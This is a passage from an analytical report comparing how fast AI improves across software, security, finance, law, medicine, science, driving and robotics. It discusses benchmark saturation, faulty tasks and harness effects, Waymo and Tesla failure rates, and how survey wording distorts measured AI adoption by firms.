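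| Finance | Finance Agent (a junior analyst's research) | 53.5%, July 2025 | 63.3%, February 2026 | 0.7 |
| Law | LegalBench (legal reasoning questions) | 84.3%, March 2025 | 87.4%, February 2026 | 0.3 |
| Law | CaseLaw (research in court decisions) | 69.9%, April 2025 | 73.4%, November 2025 | 0.3 |
| Medicine | Written diagnostic cases | 58.8%, March 2023 | 97.5%, September 2024 | 2.2 |
| Medicine | Written treatment cases | 42%, March 2023 | 86%, September 2024 | 1.4 |
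| Science | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 87.7%, December 2024 | 93%, late 2025 | 0.6 |

On benchmarks, AI improves several times as fast in software and security as in finance and law. Some of this gap is probably real, but much of it comes from differences between the tests.

The medical rows compare GPT-4 with o1-preview, so they cover an earlier period than most of the others and include the whole jump from ordinary models to the first reasoning models. No legal test in the table covers those months, so medicine's faster rate is not evidence that AI improves faster at medicine than at law. The diagnostic rate is also imprecise, because o1-preview missed a perfect score in only two of 80 attempts. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 3.2 a year.

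### Cybench and Terminal-Bench

Cybench has 40 challenges from professional-level hacking contests, in categories such as cryptography and forensics. The first people to solve them took anywhere from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Stanford HAI describes the rise from 15% to 93% as the steepest on any of its agent benchmarks. In log-odds, the gains on Cybench and Terminal-Bench are:

- Cybench: ln(0.93/0.07) − ln(0.15/0.85) = 2.59 + 1.73 = 4.32
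- Terminal-Bench: ln(0.773/0.227) − ln(0.20/0.80) = 1.23 + 1.39 = 2.61

Cybench's gain is about 1.65 times as large as Terminal-Bench's, but Terminal-Bench's took only a year, so Cybench has the faster rate only if its gain took less than about 20 months. Counting from August 2024 to February 2026 gives 18 months and a rate of 2.9 a year for Cybench. If the first Cybench score belongs to a model released before July 2024, counting from that release gives Terminal-Bench the faster rate.

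Terminal-Bench's dates are also uncertain. Version 2.0 came out in November 2025, so the score for February 2025 must belong to an older model that someone tested later. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper introducing it, reported that all the leading models scored below 65%. According to the unofficial tracker Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* (2026), the record then rose from 64.9% in late 2025 to 82.0% in April 2026. That is a gain of 0.90 in log-odds in about six months, or 1.8 a year.

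Both benchmarks are also small (Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks). If their tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% intervals are about 1.9 to 3.9 a year for Cybench and 1.9 to 3.3 a year for Terminal-Bench. These results are not good evidence that AI improved faster at hacking than at developer work.

### Saturation

Cybench can no longer measure how fast the best models are improving at cybersecurity. Anthropic runs 35 of its 40 challenges, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both solved all 35 on every attempt. The log-odds of a 100% success rate are infinite, so researchers can only calculate a minimum for the models' log-odds.

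Opus 4.6 had 30 attempts at each challenge, or 1,050 in all, and Mythos Preview had 10, or 350 in all. A model with no failures in 1,050 independent attempts probably has a failure rate below 0.3%, which puts its log-odds of success at 5.9 or higher. With 350 attempts, the failure rate is probably below 0.9%, which puts the log-odds at 4.8 or higher. Mythos Preview has the lower minimum only because Anthropic tested it fewer times.

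The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the UK AI Security Institute's earlier trend, in which cyber time horizons doubled every 4.7 months.

Saturation also makes models look more alike than they are. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 is on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Similar scores are weak evidence of equal ability where both models are close to the maximum. Other security tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on one of them, ExploitBench.

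CyberBench may also be close to its practical limit, although its best score is only 80.4%. GPT-6 Luna, which costs 13 cents per test, scores 4 percentage points below the leader, which costs $3.66. As with TaxEval, which Vals AI retired at a similar score, the slow improvement may be due to the test rather than a stall in AI progress.

### The harness

The slower rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 may also be due to the agent, which is Terminal-Bench's term for the program that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. The agent is part of the harness and can change the score considerably, so Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* gives results for combinations of model and agent. Both version 2.1 scores in the main table use OpenAI's agent, Codex CLI. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) has a result for GPT-6 Astra with another agent, Terminus 2, and the official leaderboard has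 one for GPT-5.5 with the same agent.

| Agent | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gain in log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 83.4% | 87.4% | 0.9 |
| Terminus 2 | 78.2% | 87.3% | 1.9 |

Improvement between the same two models thus appears twice as fast with Terminus 2 as with Codex CLI. Different organisations ran the two Terminus tests, so some of the difference may come from other settings. Chance also matters, because the ranges around the two Codex CLI scores, with margins of error of 2.2 and 1.8 points, just touch.

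Record scores reflect progress in both models and the software tools built around them. If a company builds a better agent around the same model, the record on Terminal-Bench rises. Combining the two is reasonable for a firm deciding what to buy, but it makes fields harder to compare, because developers may put far more effort into coding agents than into agents for tax or law.

### Faulty tasks

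In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. Nine tasks relied on outside software that had since changed. Eight gave too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests, including a task that asked for a query in one database language and tested for another. After the repairs, the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's own agent, scored 12.1% higher.

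Tasks that break over time distort a trend more than tasks that were faulty from the start, which lower the scores of old and new models alike. Newer models are tested on more broken tasks, so AI appears to improve more slowly than it does.

SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in existing software, has more serious faults. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best result in Stanford HAI's February 2026 chart is 76.8%. On the other 418 problems alone, that model's score could be as high as 92%, which would raise the log-odds from 1.2 to 2.4.

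The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a model can score higher without being better at programming. Because faulty tests lower scores and familiar problems raise them, the trend on SWE-bench Verified is a poor guide to the rate of progress in software.

Stanford HAI reports a rise on the benchmark from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025, a claim that has been widely repeated, including in The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). These figures are percentages of a human baseline, not of problems solved. Treating them as success rates, with "close to 100%" read as 98%, would give a gain of 3.5 in log-odds, larger than any yearly rate in the main table. If 98% of the baseline corresponds to the actual score of 76.8%, then 60% of it corresponds to about 47%, and the gain is only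 1.3.

Faults can also make a field look as if it has stalled. Suppose that faulty questions limit the highest possible score to k. The log-odds on the sound questions are then

log-odds = ln( p / (k − p) )

where p is the measured score. On MortgageTax, the record rose from 68.68% to 69.40% in a year. If k is 100%, this is a gain of 0.03. If k is 70%, it is a gain of 0.8, because the model has gone from failing 1.32 points' worth of sound questions to failing only 0.60. The scores alone can't show which value of k is right. Someone has to go through the failures and check how many of the "wrong" answers are really wrong.

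However, this correction can't close every gap. If TaxEval's maximum were 82%, less than 2 points above the current record, its rate would rise from 0.2 to about 0.9 a year, still only about a third of the rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Medical exams have faults as well. MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, has a figure of 23% in the review of invalid questions that Stanford HAI cites. The chart's axis label, "Precision@50", suggests that this is the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that were invalid, so the rate for the whole test is probably lower.

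### Replacing a test with a harder one

Developers often respond to a saturated benchmark by making a harder version. This helps distinguish between the best models, but scores on the old and new versions aren't comparable. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks in seven domains and includes more non-coding work than the earlier version. Every model tested on both versions scored far lower on the new one.

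| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 2.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 2.6 |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 2.9 |

A researcher could try to join the two series by adding the drop back to later scores, but the drop ranges from 2.3 to 2.9 depending on which model is used to link them. At Terminal-Bench 2.0's rate of 2.6 a year, that 0.6 difference is nearly three months of progress. An error of this size is tolerable in a trend over several years, but it could easily hide a change of pace around the date of the switch or create a false one.

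The old version also understated Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8, which was 4.9 percentage points on version 2.1 and 12.7 on version 3.0. Part of the difference arises because percentage gaps shrink as scores approach 100%, an effect that log-odds should remove. But the lead also doubles in log-odds, from 0.32 to 0.65, so the harder tasks must depend more on whatever Fable 5 is better at. Converting the old scores to log-odds can't recover that difference, because the old tasks hardly tested it.

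Version 4.0 has since replaced version 3.0, on which the best score was 34.4%. The best score in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* is 64.8%, by Claude Opus 5.5, and Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists a later best score of 67.2%, by Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of this near-doubling within months may come from the revision of 20 tasks in the new version. Comparing a single older model's scores on both versions would show whether it does.

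### Exams and everyday work in one profession

AI results can differ more between tests within a profession than between tests of different professions. In the diagnostic study, which Stanford HAI describes, o1-preview's written reasoning earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 attempts. Attending physicians did so on 28 of 80 and residents on 16. MedAgentBench gives models 300 tasks in a simulated electronic health record. The best model completed 69.7% of them, even with tools and several steps of reasoning.

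Lynch reports that nearly half of more than 500 clinical AI studies relied on exam-style questions, while only 5% used real clinical data. Researchers therefore know more about AI's progress on medical exam questions than about its progress on real clinical data.

Law has a similar gap, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 87.4% on LegalBench and 64.8% on CaseLaw. LegalBench tests whether models can spot issues, recall rules and apply them to facts. CaseLaw tests them on recent American and Canadian court decisions, which they are unlikely to have seen in training, and its questions may require using several cases at once. Models tend to rely on general knowledge in the CaseLaw tasks, even when instructed to use the documents.

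| Field | Exam-style test | Test closer to daily work | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | TaxEval, 77.1% | Finance Agent, 63.3% | 0.7 |
| Law | LegalBench, 87.4% | CaseLaw, 64.8% | 1.3 |
| Medicine | Diagnostic cases, 97.5% | MedAgentBench, 69.7% | 2.8 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond, 93% | ReplicationBench, below 20% | At least 4.0 |

The same model took both tests in finance (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and law, but not in medicine or science. The best scores on the work-like tests in finance, law and medicine are 63.3%, 73.4% and 69.7%, all within 0.5 of each other in log-odds. Comparing a medical exam with a financial workflow would show a large gap between the professions, but most of that gap comes from the choice of test.

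Science has the widest gap. ReplicationBench tests whether models can reproduce whole astrophysics papers. Stanford HAI reports that the best agent scores 38.8% on PaperArena, a test of research using scientific papers, compared with 83.5% for people with PhDs. On Terminal-Bench's science edition, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 31.4% of the tasks in the mathematical sciences but 14.8% of those in engineering.

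These are differences in level, and most scientific work has no rate of improvement to compare. Stanford HAI notes that the benchmarks in physics, astronomy, chemistry and materials science are too new to have several years of data. The 0.6 a year for science in the main table therefore describes only multiple-choice questions. Researchers have started to repeat some broader tests. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), for example, reports a new round of results on more than 2,400 research problems.

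Newer models don't consistently score higher on CaseLaw. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scored 69.9%, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 62.1%. GPT-5.2 scored 7 points lower than GPT-5.1. The benchmark has 300 validation cases and 104 test cases. If the scores come from the test cases alone, each has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The record's rise from 69.9% to 73.4% could then easily be due to chance, and CaseLaw couldn't show whether AI has improved at legal research.

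### Comparing similar tests

In the main table, most tests with fast gains require an agent to carry out a task, and most with slow gains consist of questions about a text. Software appears to improve two to three times as fast as finance when both are measured with agent tests over similar periods. Finance Agent gained 0.7 a year from July 2025 to February 2026, while Terminal-Bench 2.0 gained about 1.8 a year from late 2025 to April 2026. Comparing Terminal-Bench 2.0 with MortgageTax is less fair and makes software look nearly 80 times as fast.

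Even this smaller difference is uncertain. If each test's questions are a random sample, the 95% interval is about 0.3 to 1.1 a year for Finance Agent and 0.4 to 3.2 for Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench is also an imperfect measure of software work. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in such benchmarks often differ from developers' real workflows, and that a high score may not mean an agent is good at routine work.

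The type of test may affect the measured rate of improvement more than the field does, as the gap between the MIT workers' ratings (0.41 a year) and GDPval (about 1.2) also suggests. The MIT figure is in the same range as those for the finance and law benchmarks, which also mostly judge short written answers. AI may be improving faster at long tasks that use tools than at answering questions, in finance and law as well as in software. If so, progress in software looks unusually fast partly because its benchmarks contain more of these tasks.

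## Progress in driving and robotics

Nearly all the work in software, finance and law can be done by reading and writing text, but driving a car or loading a dishwasher also requires an AI system to control a machine in surroundings that change as it acts. Physical work is therefore where AI's rate of improvement is most likely to differ. The main evidence for a difference is METR's estimate that Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly than AI did in other domains. Results for simulated robots are less clear.

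### Distance between failures

A car can keep driving until something goes wrong, so researchers can measure the average distance or time between failures. A car that fails 50 times in 10,000 miles averages 200 miles between failures.

This measure doesn't need a set of tasks with human completion times, because the car takes about as long as a human driver would. It doesn't need a success–duration slope either. If a failure is equally likely at every moment, then

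chance of driving for time t without a failure = e^(−t/k)

where k is the mean time between failures. The chance is 50% when t is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. It is 80% at 0.22k and 99% at 0.01k. If k doubles, all three of these horizons double, so driving has the same doubling time at every success rate. In software, by contrast, horizons at 50% and 80% can grow at different rates.

### METR's estimate for Tesla

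METR used data from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two independent apps. FSD is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a person has to supervise. METR counted each disengagement as a failure. A disengagement happens when the system stops driving, usually because the person takes over. METR left out software versions with few city or highway miles, gave the two kinds of road equal weight, and assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways.

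Suppose a version averages 100 miles between disengagements, half in the city and half on highways. At the assumed speeds, those miles take 2.5 hours, and multiplying by ln 2 gives a 50% horizon of 104 minutes. The assumed speeds affect the horizon but not the doubling time, because they change every version's result by the same factor.

The resulting doubling time of 20 months is about 0.6 doublings a year. Relative to Tesla, a domain that doubles every four months gains a factor of 5.3 in one year and 28 in two. If driving trails that domain, its lag grows by 9.6 months a year.

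The data are weak because the drivers who report disengagements also decide where to use the system. METR warns that drivers may use it only in conditions they know it can handle, which would make the measured horizon too long. If they start using it on harder roads as it improves, measured growth will be slower than actual growth. Drivers may also take over out of caution when they didn't need to.

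METR thinks the choice of company is a bigger problem, because Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell how to interpret the claim and found no suitable data from the company. The 20-month figure therefore describes only Tesla's product, which may not be typical of the best driving systems.

### What counts as a failure

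*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses more recent data from Waymo's reports to the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo also publishes crash rates for its driverless cars and estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. The next table shows both as miles between crashes.

| Event | Waymo | Human drivers | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
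| Stop for remote assistance | 206 miles | | California, third quarter of 2026 |
| Collision, however minor | 166,000 miles | | California, third quarter of 2026 |
| Crash with any injury | 1.35 million miles | 252,000 miles | All cities, to about September 2025 |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 3.2 million miles | 602,000 miles | All cities, to about September 2025 |

The choice of which event to count affects the measured rate of improvement as well as the level. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the average distance between collisions in California rose 70%, from about 97,000 miles to 166,000, while the same cars' rate of remote-assistance stops stayed flat at 4.9 per 1,000 miles.

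The drop in collisions is too large to be chance, but a single quarter is a poor basis for a trend. Nearly half of the miles in the third quarter were driven without a passenger, up from 41% in the second. This increase can't fully explain the drop in collisions, because collisions per ride also fell, by 29%.

### Waymo's injury crashes over time

Injury crashes give a longer series. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* counts 22 injury crashes in Waymo's first 22 million driverless miles, up to June 2024. The Waymo data that Stanford HAI reproduces include 94 injury crashes up to September 2025. At Waymo's published injury-crash rate, that total implies about 127 million miles.

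Later editions give only the difference from human drivers. Waymo reported 544 fewer injury crashes in one edition and 707 fewer in a later one, a reduction of 82% both times. These counts are proportional to the miles driven, which a forum post, *Autonomous driving safety*, gives as 170 million and 220 million. Together, these figures imply that Waymo had about 36 injury crashes in the 50 million miles up to March 2026.

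| Driverless miles | Injury crashes | Miles per injury crash |
|---|---|---|
| First 22 million, to June 2024 | 22 | 1.0 million |
| Next 105 million, to September 2025 | 72 | 1.5 million |
| About 50 million, to March 2026 | About 36 | About 1.4 million |

The increase from 1.0 to 1.5 million miles is about half a doubling in a little over a year. Because there were so few crashes, the 95% interval is wide, from a slight deterioration to 1.2 doublings. This is consistent with Tesla's 0.6 doublings a year, but not with a four-month doubling time, which would have produced three or more doublings. Waymo has since reported 841 fewer injury crashes, again a reduction of 82%.

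Editions of Waymo's crash data may not be fully comparable, because the company changes its data and methods between them, as its release notes explain (Waymo, 2025). Its estimate for human drivers rose from about 3.0 injury crashes per million miles in 2024 to 3.97 in the later data. Part of that rise may come from a different mix of cities, since the human rate is 7.91 in San Francisco and 2.04 in Phoenix.

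Crashes also depend on other drivers. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* examined 45 major crashes and attributed most of them to human error. In the data to September 2025, 44 of Waymo's 94 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and in many of them, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo from behind. If half of Waymo's injury crashes were unavoidable, even a perfect driving system could only double the distance between injury crashes. Driving skill may therefore improve faster than this distance grows.

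An independent study supports the level of safety that Waymo reports, but not any trend. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety on about 50 million driverless miles, which found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. For all crashes, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own data show 89% fewer injury crashes. A city's result can depend heavily on which crashes researchers count.

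Other companies' published data are less useful for measuring the rate of improvement. According to Futurism's *Wreck Less*, Tesla reported three crashes in the first month of its robotaxi service, over about 7,000 miles. With only three crashes, the true average could be anywhere from 800 to 11,000 miles per crash. According to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026), Robin Li, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has claimed that its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, has a safety record about 10 times that of human drivers. The claim can't be compared with Waymo's figures without crash counts and a definition of a crash.

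### Why trips are a poor measure of skill

The number of driverless trips has grown much faster than their safety has improved. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports about 50,000 paid Waymo rides a week in May 2024, and Stanford HAI reports around 450,000 by late 2025, so rides doubled about every six months. Apollo Go went from 1.5 million trips in 2022 to about 11 million in 2025, doubling roughly once a year. While Waymo's trips grew ninefold, its distance between injury crashes rose by perhaps half.

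A company can increase its trips by adding cars and cities, without improving its software. Baidu (2026) reports that Apollo Go's fully driverless rides in Shenzhen rose by about 170% in one quarter, but the software is unlikely to have improved that much in three months.

Permission also matters, as Waymo's experience in California shows. Its weekly rides there fell from about 315,000 in June 2026 to 288,000 in July and August, during a pause in freeway driving, then reached a record of about 357,000 in September, after freeway rides resumed. In August the state approved a large expansion, and the area on which Waymo reports grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298. Yet total rides were 3% lower in the third quarter than in the second.

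In November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Permission to operate is therefore partly evidence of skill, because regulators respond to failures. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so a crash rate would not count them.

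### Robots in simulation

Stanford HAI contrasts an 89.4% success rate for robots in controlled simulations with 12% for household tasks. The 89.4% comes from RLBench, a set of 18 short tasks such as picking up and stacking objects. The 12% comes from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which was also simulated. The comparison is therefore mainly between short and long tasks, and it doesn't show how much worse robots do in real homes.

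Task length alone could produce a gap of this size. If a household job had 19 steps, each as easy as an RLBench task, a robot that had to get every step right would complete the job about 12% of the time (0.894^19). The contest's partial scores fit this explanation, since the winning system achieved about 26% of the required goals, twice its rate of fully completed tasks.

On RLBench, the best score rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% in 2025, a gain of 0.7 in log-odds per year. Scores in the household contest rose by 1.6 in log-odds in about a year, but the set of tasks changed.

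The driving formula offers another way to compare these results. For tasks of fixed length, success rises from p₁ to p₂ if the mean time between failures grows by a factor of

ln(p₁) / ln(p₂)

For the household contest's rise from 12.4% to 41.2%, the formula gives ln(0.124)/ln(0.412) = 2.35, or 1.2 doublings. The next table applies the formula to four tests and adds METR's estimate for Tesla.

| Domain | Change in success rate | Doublings a year |
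|---|---|---|
| Developer tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 20% to 77.3% in a year | 2.6 |
| Simulated household tasks (BEHAVIOR) | 12.4% to 41.2% in about a year | 1.2 |
| Simulated manipulation (RLBench) | 48% to 89.4% in about three years | 0.9 |
| A junior analyst's research (Finance Agent) | 53.5% to 63.3% in seven months | 0.8 |
| Driving (Tesla) | | 0.6 |

These figures are rough because the formula assumes that failures are equally likely throughout a task. By these figures, physical work is well behind software but close to financial research. Driving is at the slow end of the range, but the simulated robots improved at least as fast as AI did at one kind of office work.

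Success in simulation may not carry over to real machines, and results from workplaces rarely include failures. Stanford HAI reports that a Figure AI humanoid robot spent 11 months at a BMW plant, ran for over 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Its output was about 72 parts an hour. To calculate the time between failures, researchers would also need to know how often a person had to step in.

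### Tests of physical understanding

Many "physical AI" benchmarks don't involve a robot, so they don't measure whether a physical machine completes a task. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, compared 51 models on 12 such benchmarks. Ten are multiple-choice, with questions such as which object is closer or where a robot could put something down. The other two require the model to mark a point in an image.

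The researchers extracted the first principal component of the 12 tests, which explained 55.2% of the variance, and compared it with a similar component from nine general language and vision benchmarks. The two components ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95 (95% interval 0.82 to 0.97). General model ability is therefore the main thing these physical tests have in common.

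The tests also measure some more specific skills. Removing the effect of general ability reduced the average correlation between the tests from 0.487 to 0.250, but the two pointing tests remained closely related. A small model that Tencent built for physical tasks also ranked sixth on a shorter set of four tests, ahead of much larger general models.

Scores on these tests could rise quickly just because general models improve, without any robot becoming better at household chores. A model may correctly identify where to grasp a cup but still apply too much force or fail to react when the cup slips. The inaccurate mouse clicks on OSWorld were a similar problem. The audit includes no results from real machines, so it can't show whether the specific skills it found help robots handle objects or move around.

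### Why physical work might improve more slowly

Stanford HAI calls data the biggest constraint on robots. Language models learn from billions of pages of existing text, whereas robot data is slow and expensive to collect because it requires a physical robot or a detailed simulation. This plausibly explains slow progress in household robotics, but it is a weaker explanation for driving. Tesla trains its system on video of human driving, and Apollo Go's cars have covered more than 390 million autonomous kilometres. Driving companies instead lack examples of rare failures, which become harder to collect as their cars improve.

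Testing also takes longer as reliability rises. To show with 95% confidence that a car has no more than one serious failure per million miles, a company needs about 3 million miles without such a failure. To show that the rate is no more than half that, it needs about 6 million. A major software update can make some earlier evidence out of date. By contrast, a company can test a coding agent on thousands of tasks at once and repeat the test the next day.

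Simulation can speed up testing, though perhaps by less than company claims suggest. Baidu's Apollo World generates up to 100,000 km of simulated driving a day, which Baidu equates to about three years of road tests by one car, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. But Apollo Go's whole fleet covered about 34 million km in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 370,000 km a day, so the simulator adds only about a quarter to the fleet's distance. Its main benefit is probably letting engineers create dangerous situations on demand.

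Hardware can fail even when the software works. The crash that Understanding AI considered most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. A better AI model can't prevent a mechanical failure like that, but one such case among 45 major crashes is little evidence that hardware is what slows improvement in driving.

High reliability requirements explain why self-driving is adopted late better than they explain why it improves slowly. Going from one failure in 200 miles to one in 200,000 takes about ten doublings. That is a little over three years at one doubling every four months, but nearly 17 years at Tesla's rate. Even if AI improved as fast at driving as at software, people would have to wait longer to use it without supervision, because a crash can do more harm than a bug that a programmer catches in review.

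Tesla's progress may also look slower than software's partly because METR measured driving with data from everyday use, which includes awkward situations that benchmark designers leave out. Every other domain in its comparison was measured with a benchmark. On a rough estimate, the 80% horizon in OpenAI's own research work doubled only about every 19 months, close to Tesla's 20.

### Whether robotics is about to speed up

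Bringing general-purpose AI into robots could make progress faster. Older robots had separate programs for seeing, planning and moving. A vision-language-action model replaces these with one network that turns camera images and written instructions directly into movements. Models from the company Physical Intelligence can fold laundry on different kinds of robot without retraining for the task. If this approach works widely, robots could benefit from each improvement in general models, and data from one machine could help train another.

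Data may also become less scarce. Stanford HAI reports that the Chinese company AgiBot has about 100 remotely operated humanoids running for up to 17 hours a day. At full use, they would produce about 1,700 hours of experience daily, more than Figure AI's robot logged in 11 months at BMW. Nvidia's Cosmos and similar systems generate artificial training data, and Unitree sells a humanoid for $4,900, which makes physical trials cheaper.

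The main reply is that most of this evidence shows effort and investment rather than better performance. Stanford HAI considers vision-language-action models still a research technology, with a wide gap between what they can do in controlled settings and in the real world. It also notes that companies mostly describe their milestones for humanoid robots as future plans. More data will help less if it comes from a few factories or from simulations that get friction and contact wrong.

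The household contest is the best sign of acceleration so far, since its score more than tripled in about a year. But a robot that completes 41% of its tasks still needs a person there to deal with the failures. A stronger test would run the same physical robots in the same homes or factories for several years and record the hours between human interventions.

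## What use by firms and workers shows

Robotaxi trips have grown much faster than the cars' safety, so rising use can be a poor guide to rising skill. Still, records of use exist for every sector, including many without good tests. Treating a rise in use as evidence of a rise in capability takes four premises:

1. More firms in a sector say they use AI than before.
2. Their answers mean the same thing each time, so use really has risen.
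3. Use rose because firms got more out of AI, not because it became cheaper, legal or less of a liability.
4. Firms got more out of AI because it became better at their work, not because they had connected it to their software or learned how to use it.

To compare the rates in two sectors, we also have to assume that the same gain in capability brings in the same share of new users in both. That is unlikely if mistakes are far more serious in one sector than in the other.

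### When AI becomes worth using

A firm gains from using AI on a task if

p × V − (1 − p) × L > c

Here p is the chance of a usable answer, V is what a usable answer saves, L is the loss from a bad one, and c is the cost per task of running the AI, checking its work and connecting it to the firm's software. Rearranging gives the success rate at which AI starts to pay:

p > (L + c) / (L + V)

The next table uses invented costs, with V fixed at $50.

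| Situation | L | c | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $150 | $20 | 85% |
| The price of AI falls | $150 | $10 | 80% |
| A new law limits liability for mistakes | $50 | $20 | 70% |
| Connecting AI to the firm's software costs more than expected | $150 | $30 | 90% |

A system that succeeds 75% of the time isn't worth using at first, but becomes worth using when the law changes, even though it hasn't improved. Regulation can also forbid the use of AI, whatever its success rate. Employees who don't know that AI can do a task won't try it, so use can keep rising for years after AI stops improving, as more of them learn what it can do.

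Connecting AI to a company's systems can matter a great deal even for simple tasks. Wan and colleagues compared two estimates of how much time AI could save restaurant hosts on taking reservations. The saving was 80–100% according to a standard rubric but 0–25% in a step-by-step simulation, partly because a chatbot can't update a waiting list or message customers unless someone connects it to the restaurant's systems. Across all occupations, the main obstacles in the simulations were privacy rules and companies' proprietary systems, apart from built-in limits such as the need for physical work.

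Flat use is also poor evidence that capability has stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reports that 12.1% of working-age Americans used generative AI at work every day in August 2024, and 12.6% a year later. Yet METR's time horizon for software more than tripled in the last six months of that period.

### A rule change without better AI

Suppose a country has 1,000 accounting firms, 250 large and 750 small. A privacy rule lets them use AI on clients' records only if the AI runs on their own computers, a setup only large firms can afford. Two hundred of the large firms do this, so adoption in the sector is 20%. In July the regulator also allows approved outside services, and by December 200 small firms have signed up. Adoption has doubled to 40%, but every firm uses the same model, and it still makes the same mistakes.

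A survey that reports only the sector's total can't distinguish this from an improvement in AI. Other data could.

| Extra data | If only the rule changed | If AI improved |
|---|---|---|
| Use among large firms, which could already afford AI | Stays at 80% | Probably rises |
| Use in a neighbouring country that kept its old rule | Hardly rises | Rises there too |
| Date when use begins to climb | July | Soon after a better model comes out |
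| Share of AI answers that accountants correct, on a fixed set of tasks | Stays the same | Falls |

If adoption in the neighbouring country rose from 20% to 23% over the same months, the rule change would account for about 17 of the 20 percentage points, provided that adoption would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both countries. Only the correction rate measures capability directly.

### The Census Bureau's change of question

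The main American figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has a rotating sample of about 1.2 million businesses. From September 2023, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, it broadened the question to cover use in "any of its business functions". Measured adoption rose almost at once from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording, because firms could now count uses such as marketing and accounting.

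*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the size of the jump differed between industries. The old rates in the table are calculated from the changes given in the paper.

| Industry | Old question, autumn 2025 | New question, end of 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% | 2.6 |
| Finance | 16.6% | About 30% | 1.8 |
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33% | 1.5 |
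| All firms | 9.6% | 18% | 1.9 |

Anyone who didn't know the question had changed would conclude that adoption in manufacturing had more than doubled within weeks. Researchers can't correct the old figures by multiplying them all by 1.9, because that would raise the figures for professional services far too much and those for manufacturing too little.

Even the new question may miss a lot of use. In Europe, where statisticians ask about eight specific AI technologies, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. If the same ratio held in America, where 7% of firms used AI in production in early 2025, about 34% would have used it for some purpose, twice the share measured with the new question. The St. Louis Fed economists suspect that a list of technologies helps firms recall uses they would overlook when answering a single general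 question.

### How fast adoption rises in each industry

Answers to the old question can be used to calculate how fast adoption grew while that question was in use. In the year to September 2025, adoption in finance rose from about 7.3% to 16.6%, an increase of 127%. The median increase for five large industries was 76%.

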